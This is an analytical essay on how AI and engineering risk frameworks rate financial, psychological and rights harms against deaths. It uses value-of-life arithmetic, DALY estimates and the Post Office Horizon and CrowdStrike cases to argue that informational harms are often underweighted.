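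The American thresholds could still change. New York's oversight office must recommend any updates to the law in annual reports from 2028, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. Illinois will publish similar recommendations from 2029. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

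## Do lower ratings for informational harm reflect a mistake?

Some scales rank a financial loss with a death only when the loss is far larger than official values of life would justify, while on others the loss can be far smaller than those values. The evidence of a mistake is better for mental illness and wrongful convictions, which several scales count only if somebody dies. The usual reasons for ranking death first are sound, but they rarely justify leaving other harms out.

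### Dollars per death

Several frameworks put a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same severity level. Dividing the money by the deaths gives a rough value per death. The last column compares that value with the $14.2 million that American transport officials use as the value of preventing one death.

| Scale | Deaths | Money | Money per death | Multiple of $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
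| MIL-STD-882E, top level | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 0.7 |
| xAI's policy | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | About 7 |
| Saeri and colleagues' rubric, top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 0.007 |

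OpenAI's rate is approximate because its wording is vague. Equating $200 billion with 2,000 deaths gives a rate of $100 million per death, but the rate falls to $40 million if the number of deaths is 5,000.

A severity level can list two thresholds joined by "or" without treating them as equally bad, just as a school can close if the temperature falls below −20°C or the boiler breaks. Deaths also come in whole numbers, so a scale that puts one death at the top cannot match it precisely to a financial loss. The Department of Defense put one death beside $1 million in one edition of its safety standard and beside $10 million in the next, which probably doesn't mean that it had come to value lives ten times as much. But an assessor who follows the current standard will still give a $9 million loss a lower rating than a death, whether or not the standard was meant to equate a death with $10 million.

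### The value of a statistical life

The $14.2 million is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk and is not the price of any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 for a measure that cuts their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million and could expect to save one life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has grown with prices and real incomes.

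When the current military standard was issued in 2012, its $10 million threshold was worth slightly more than one statistical life. The threshold hasn't changed and is now worth only 70% of one, so if anything the standard gives a little too much weight to the financial losses it counts. Near the bottom of the scale, the transport department's guidance values a minor injury at 0.3% of a death, or $42,600. If a burn that makes its victim miss a day's work is a typical minor injury, the $100,000 threshold for a marginal financial loss is about 2.3 times too high, which matters little on a scale with tenfold steps. Valuing the burn at $2,000 would instead imply that the threshold is fifty times too high.

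The three states' threshold is also close to the benchmark if the victims die. If they survive, the gap is much wider, because the laws treat 50 serious injuries the same as 50 deaths. The transport department values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death, so 50 of them come to about $75 million, compared with $1 billion. The laws' definition of serious injury may cover worse injuries than the department's, which would narrow the gap.

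Only OpenAI's older framework clearly discounts financial loss relative to death. The rubric in the Delphi survey of AI experts does the opposite, ranking a $100 billion loss with a million deaths even though that sum is worth about 7,000 lives at the transport department's value. Matching a million deaths would require a financial threshold of about $14 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% line they used to compare chances of catastrophe. Raising the threshold to $14 trillion would be a very large change, and it would probably lower the chances experts gave to risks they judged mainly by money.

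The benchmark value of a prevented death is also open to dispute. British transport officials put it at only two to three million pounds, which would make even the military standard's financial threshold too high. The CPSC, the American product safety regulator, once proposed doubling the value for children, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. If a child's life is worth $28.4 million, the state laws give too much weight to money when the victims are children.

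How a loss is spread also matters. The value of a statistical life is most reliable for small losses to many people, because researchers derive it from small payments. A loss of $14.2 million is about as bad as one death if 100,000 people lose $142 each. The same loss is probably worse if 71 people lose $200,000 each, because that may be everything they own. Fixed dollar thresholds don't account for this difference or for how rich or poor the victims are.

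So these numbers show no general bias against money. But they cover only money, and no similar division is possible for distress, lost privacy or a false conviction.

### Horizon and the CrowdStrike outage

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Some Fujitsu employees already knew that it could show losses that did not exist. The Post Office nevertheless treated Horizon's figures as reliable, demanded that the postmasters who ran the branches make up the reported shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

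The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence that included Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Many people lost their homes or businesses, and some went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The Inquiry could not establish the cause in every case but considered the link a real possibility. At least 59 people told the Inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

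Harjinder Butoy, who ran a branch in Nottinghamshire, was one of those convicted. In 2008 a court sentenced him to 39 months in prison for stealing from the Post Office, and he served about 14. He sold his premises at a large loss and spent ten years in bankruptcy. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in April 2021, but he still had not found a job when he gave evidence to the Inquiry.

The CrowdStrike outage was much faster. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft,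 $5.4 billion.

The table applies seven scales to the two cases. OpenAI's policy, the state laws and the EU's AI Act cover only AI, so the table applies them to hypothetical versions of the cases in which an AI system did the same damage.

| Scale | Horizon | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic if it caused even one suicide; otherwise mostly off the scale | Catastrophic if a crashed computer counts as damaged equipment |
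| FIPS 199, for US federal agencies | High if it caused a death; otherwise moderate, judging by the standard's examples of harm to individuals | High, because of the financial losses |
| Saeri and colleagues' rubric | 3 out of 5 for deaths, 4 for money | 4 out of 5 for money |
| UN Guiding Principles | Severe for its gravity, its reach and the difficulty of undoing it | Severe mainly for its reach |
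| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not catastrophic: many incidents, and no conduct on the laws' list | Not catastrophic: over $1 billion, but no conduct on the list |
| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system | Serious incident, as a breach of rights | Doubtful, because most of the disruption was reversible |

Considering only the harm to the postmasters, the military standard and FIPS 199 give Horizon their top rating only because of the deaths. Without the deaths, a thousand false convictions would have no obvious place in the military standard and would get only a middle rating under FIPS 199. The cost of compensation is so large that the Post Office's own losses could now justify a high rating under FIPS 199, but that rating would measure the harm to the organisation responsible for the scandal rather than to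 the postmasters.

These ratings also rely on hindsight. An engineer who assessed Horizon in 1999 would have seen an accounting program that controlled no dangerous equipment, for which the military standard requires no safety-specific work. The engineer would have had to imagine false debts, prosecutions and prison before expecting suicides. A scale with a level for wrongful accusations would have made that chain much easier to notice, because accounting data is obviously used to accuse people of theft.

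The outage was a single incident that cost more than five times the states' threshold, but their list does not include a faulty update by a company in full control of its software.

### Horizon's toll in healthy years

Researchers can compare mental illness with death by counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or lost years of healthy life. They estimate the toll of an illness by multiplying the number of people who have it by the number of years it lasts and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project give mild depression a weight of 0.145, moderate depression 0.396 and severe depression 0.658. Each death adds the years that the person would otherwise have lived.

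Nobody knows how many people Horizon made ill. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry did not collect medical evidence about individuals. Its *New report outlines how Horizon scandal impacted mental and physical health* describes people who needed medical help or had suicidal thoughts, but those who suffered most were probably the most likely to testify.

The number of claimants is a rough measure of how many people Horizon harmed. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 people had received compensation. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 30 April 2026* (2026) reports that the largest scheme alone had received 13,982 claims, though some may be invalid. The estimates below assume 1,000 convicted people, 12,000 other victims, and 30 years of life lost for each person who died by suicide.

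| Group | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 convicted people | 25% have mild depression for 2 years: 73 DALYs | 50% have moderate depression for 5 years: 990 | 80% have severe depression for 10 years: 5,264 |
| 12,000 other victims | 5% have mild depression for 1 year: 87 | 20% have mild depression for 2 years: 696 | 40% have moderate depression for 5 years: 9,504 |
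| 13 suicides | None caused by Horizon: 0 | All caused by Horizon: 390 | All caused by Horizon: 390 |
| Total | About 160 | About 2,100 | About 15,200 |

If a typical accidental death means the loss of 40 years of life, these totals are equivalent to 4, 52 and 379 deaths. The range is too wide to support a precise rating. In the middle estimate, though, more than 80% of the harm comes from depression, so a scale that counted only deaths would miss most of it.

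The result is most sensitive to the assumptions about people who were not convicted. If their depression was moderate instead of mild, the middle estimate rises by about 1,200 DALYs, or 58%. Doubling the length of illness among the convicted adds 990, and leaving out every suicide subtracts only 390. A survey of less badly affected people would therefore do more to narrow the range than further study of the worst cases, on which investigators naturally concentrate.

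Judged by the same weights, injury scales seem to rate mental illness too low. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a weight of 0.039 to life with one leg amputated and a good artificial limb. Five years of moderate depression therefore add up to about as much lost health as 50 years with the artificial leg. Under the military standard, the amputation would count as critical because it is a permanent partial disability. One worker's depression would probably count as marginal, even if it lasted for years, because it leads to lost work days but is not permanent.

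Many people would reject that exchange. The researchers derived the weights largely from surveys in which people read short descriptions of two patients and said which one was healthier. Judging who is healthier is different from judging whose life is worse, and a few lines of text may not convey what losing a leg is like. However, the comparison would have to be wrong by a very large factor to support the military standard's order.

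DALYs also leave out much of what happened to the postmasters. They don't count Butoy's 14 months in prison unless the imprisonment damaged his health, and they don't count his lost business or reputation. The estimates omit the postmasters' relatives, some of whom developed mental illnesses.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Death deserves a high rating because nobody can reverse it or compensate the victim. A bank, however, can refund a stolen deposit the next day, and the customer may be almost as well off as before. This difference is the best argument for rating informational harm lower, and the argument is correct for many financial losses.

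But some informational harms are permanent, unlike many physical injuries. When Janine Powell, a postmistress in Devon, went to prison for theft, her ten-year-old daughter had to change schools and live with a family friend. The Court of Appeal quashed Powell's conviction in 2021 but could not restore the months she and her daughter had lost.

Repayment can also be slow and incomplete. Total compensation was about £1,666 million in the July 2026 figures, more than 25 years after the Post Office installed Horizon. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reported in October that 87% of claims had been settled and that wrongly prosecuted postmasters had until the following summer to apply. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and says legal costs and payments to litigation funders took a large part of some settlements.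 Several postmasters died before receiving full compensation.

A severity scale could allow for repayment by rating the losses victims are likely to still have after, say, six months. Card fraud that the bank refunds within a week would then get a low rating, while a false debt that leads to bankruptcy would get a high one, even if a government paid compensation 20 years later. Assessors would have to justify assuming that somebody will repay the money, just as they have to justify assuming that a guard will keep hands out of a machine.

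### Causes that are hard to trace

Bodily harm is often easier to attribute to a product than psychological harm. Investigators can examine the wiring of a heater that caught fire, but a chatbot user who becomes depressed might have become depressed anyway. Even after years of hearings, the Inquiry was cautious about the cause of the 13 suicides. A regulator who gave every alleged psychological harm a high rating could therefore act on weak evidence.

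Doubt about whether software caused a person's depression is a reason to lower the estimate of how likely the software is to do harm, or to state a wider range, but it doesn't make the depression milder. A matrix already rates likelihood separately, so an assessor who also lowers the severity rating counts the same doubt twice. Bodily harm can be equally hard to trace, as with a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure to asbestos.

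Software can also produce evidence that hides its part in the harm. Jacqueline McDonald, a postmistress in Oxfordshire, contacted the Post Office's helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balances before auditors arrived. Prosecutors then charged her with theft and false accounting. Her barrister advised her to admit theft to get a shorter sentence, and she did. Anyone who looked up the case afterwards would have found a confession and accounts that seemed to confirm it. If assessors gave lower ratings to harms with uncertain causes, they would lower the ratings most for software that produced convincing false evidence.

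### Limited attention

OpenAI says it set the bar so high in its Preparedness Framework because a safety team that treats everything as severe can't prioritize. This is a good reason for a high threshold, but it doesn't explain why the financial threshold should be about seven times as high as the one for deaths.

If a company's attention is scarce, unequal thresholds waste some of it. At the transport department's value for a life, an attack that killed 2,000 people would do $28 billion of harm, and it would meet OpenAI's definition. A financial attack that cost $150 billion would arguably fall short of "hundreds of billions", although it would do as much harm as about 10,600 deaths. A company that wanted to prevent the most harm would look at the financial attack first, if the two were equally likely and equally preventable.

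Some harms may be easier to prevent than others. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies should first prioritise risks with few feasible defences. They point out that physical defences against chemical or biological attacks are often slower and more expensive than software patches, so it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for weapons than for cyberattacks. This justifies giving weapons a higher priority without claiming that cyberattacks do less damage. However, the argument is specific to cyberattacks and does not cover harms such as a loss of public trust in elections, which no software patch can repair.

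### Faults in the matrix itself

Risk matrices have general weaknesses that better severity levels would not fix. Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose that one software fault has a 9% chance of costing customers $900,000, and another has a 2% chance of costing them $1.1 million. The expected losses are $81,000 and $22,000, so the first risk is almost four times as large. If severity levels begin at $100,000 and $1 million, and one likelihood band covers all probabilities from 1% to 10%, the second fault gets a higher severity level and the same likelihood rating, so it may get the higher priority.

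Cox also found that matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many comparisons between bodily and informational harm fit this pattern, because they weigh a few possible deaths against frequent small losses. The matrix may therefore rank the harms in the wrong order even if every threshold matches the benchmark.

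Organisations can avoid the worst errors by estimating expected losses directly where they have figures and using the matrix only for other harms. Direct estimates are easier to make for fraud, where banks keep records, than for manipulation.

### One unit or several columns

One possible fix is to convert every harm into the same unit, such as dollars or DALYs. This would expose exchange rates like OpenAI's, which readers can otherwise find only by dividing one threshold by the other. Assessors could also add different harms together.

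The two disasters show how converting harms to a single number can mislead. At $14.2 million per life, Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage is equivalent to 380 deaths. Horizon's health toll is equivalent to 52 in the middle estimate. Yet most people who read about both would probably think Horizon was worse. This is partly because the Horizon figure leaves out prison, ruined reputations and the money that people lost. The CrowdStrike losses also fell mainly on large companies and their shareholders, and some of the money may have gone to other businesses rather than being lost, as when a stranded passenger bought a ticket from another airline. Readers can't see these differences in a single number unless they know how the assessor calculated it.

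Choosing a unit of harm is partly a value judgment. Raman and colleagues note that people may tolerate quite different risks depending on whether they measure harm by lives lost or by quality of life. Horizon harmed thousands of people if harm is measured by quality of life, but at most 13 if it is measured by lives lost, going by the deaths that families have reported.

Parallel columns avoid some of this trouble. A scale can have separate columns for injury, money, mental health and rights, and an assessor can use whichever gives the highest level, so harms without a price count too. But somebody still has to decide which entries belong in the same row, and those decisions can be inconsistent. In the Delphi rubric, a death is equated with ten times as much money at level 3 as at level 5.

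Columns would work better if framework developers checked each row against an outside benchmark and published the result. They could compare financial losses with the value of a statistical life, and mental illness with disability weights. For rights and privacy, they could ask members of the public to compare specific cases, such as a month in prison on a false charge and a broken leg. The answers would vary, but an error of two levels would be easy to see. Developers would need to repeat the comparison every few years because benchmarks change. The transport department's value of a statistical life, for example, rose by 56% between 2012 and 2025.

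### Thresholds in steps

Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales for how severe each kind of harm can become. Their example for deaths starts with steps of 0 to 10 and 11 to 100. They also suggest separate scales for particular sectors or types of harm. Finally, they suggest a margin of safety, so that companies act when an increase in risk is "substantial" rather than waiting until it is severe.

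Grading would most improve rules that have a single high threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a $150 billion loss may fall below the threshold, just as a $150 loss does. With steps at $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, the company could investigate at the first, report at the second and delay a release at the third. In the Horizon case, postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the Post Office installed the software, so an early step that required an outside review after ten disputed prosecutions could have led to one many years before the courts intervened.

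Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk broadly enough to include damage to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes in social values. Some of their proposed thresholds do not depend on how many people die. For example, they would consider it intolerable for a model to comply with requests for illegal content such as sexual abuse material. For discrimination, they suggest comparing outcomes between groups, and say that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a recruitment program accepted 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio would be 0.7, below that range. They add that the test is only meaningful if evaluators also check outcomes for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

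Thresholds for misinformation are harder to set. Raman and colleagues offer a sample threshold based on how far false content spreads and how many people engage with it, but they use x and y in place of percentages. They say they are not setting final limits, and they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Still, the missing percentages suggest that much work remains, since a company could adopt the sample wording and choose percentages so high that it would never reach them.

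They want governments to help set the limits, partly because people differ in how much risk they will accept. Damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. A threshold of $1 billion therefore gives less protection to people in poor countries, where that sum represents many more people's savings. Legislators could instead express the threshold in months of typical local income, which would also keep it up to date as wages rise.

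### Adding up small harms

Raman and colleagues also say that thresholds should account for small harms that compound. The simplest way is to add up the harm that one fault or design choice does to all users over a fixed period, and rate that total instead of each event. Horizon's false shortfalls ranged from tens of pounds to more than £200,000. Rated branch by branch, few or none would have reached the military standard's critical level, but the compensation alone now comes to more than $2 billion.

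A rule about adding up harm will do little unless it requires the company that receives the complaints to count them and show the total to someone independent. The family of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster who took his own life in 2013, say the helpdesk made him feel that he was the only one with balancing problems. Many other postmasters made the same complaint. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have added up the losses, but none of the postmasters could.

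The same rule should cover injuries, or the bias would just move to the other side.

Adding up small harms across many people can produce strange results. If a pop-up message wastes one minute of a billion people's time, the total is about 1,900 years, or about 48 lives of 40 years each. Few people would call that a disaster on the scale of a plane crash. Philosophers disagree about whether any number of trivial annoyances can outweigh a death, and product safety teams have to rate harms before that question is settled.

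A practical answer is to ignore harms below a minimum size per person, such as the loss of a day's pay. This would exclude the pop-up but still count the 10,000 workers left without wages. However, a fraudster could take $30 from each of a million people and stay below the minimum. There is little reason to set a minimum for financial losses, because records give an exact total. A minimum makes more sense for wasted time and mild irritation, whose totals depend heavily on guesses about how much each person minded.
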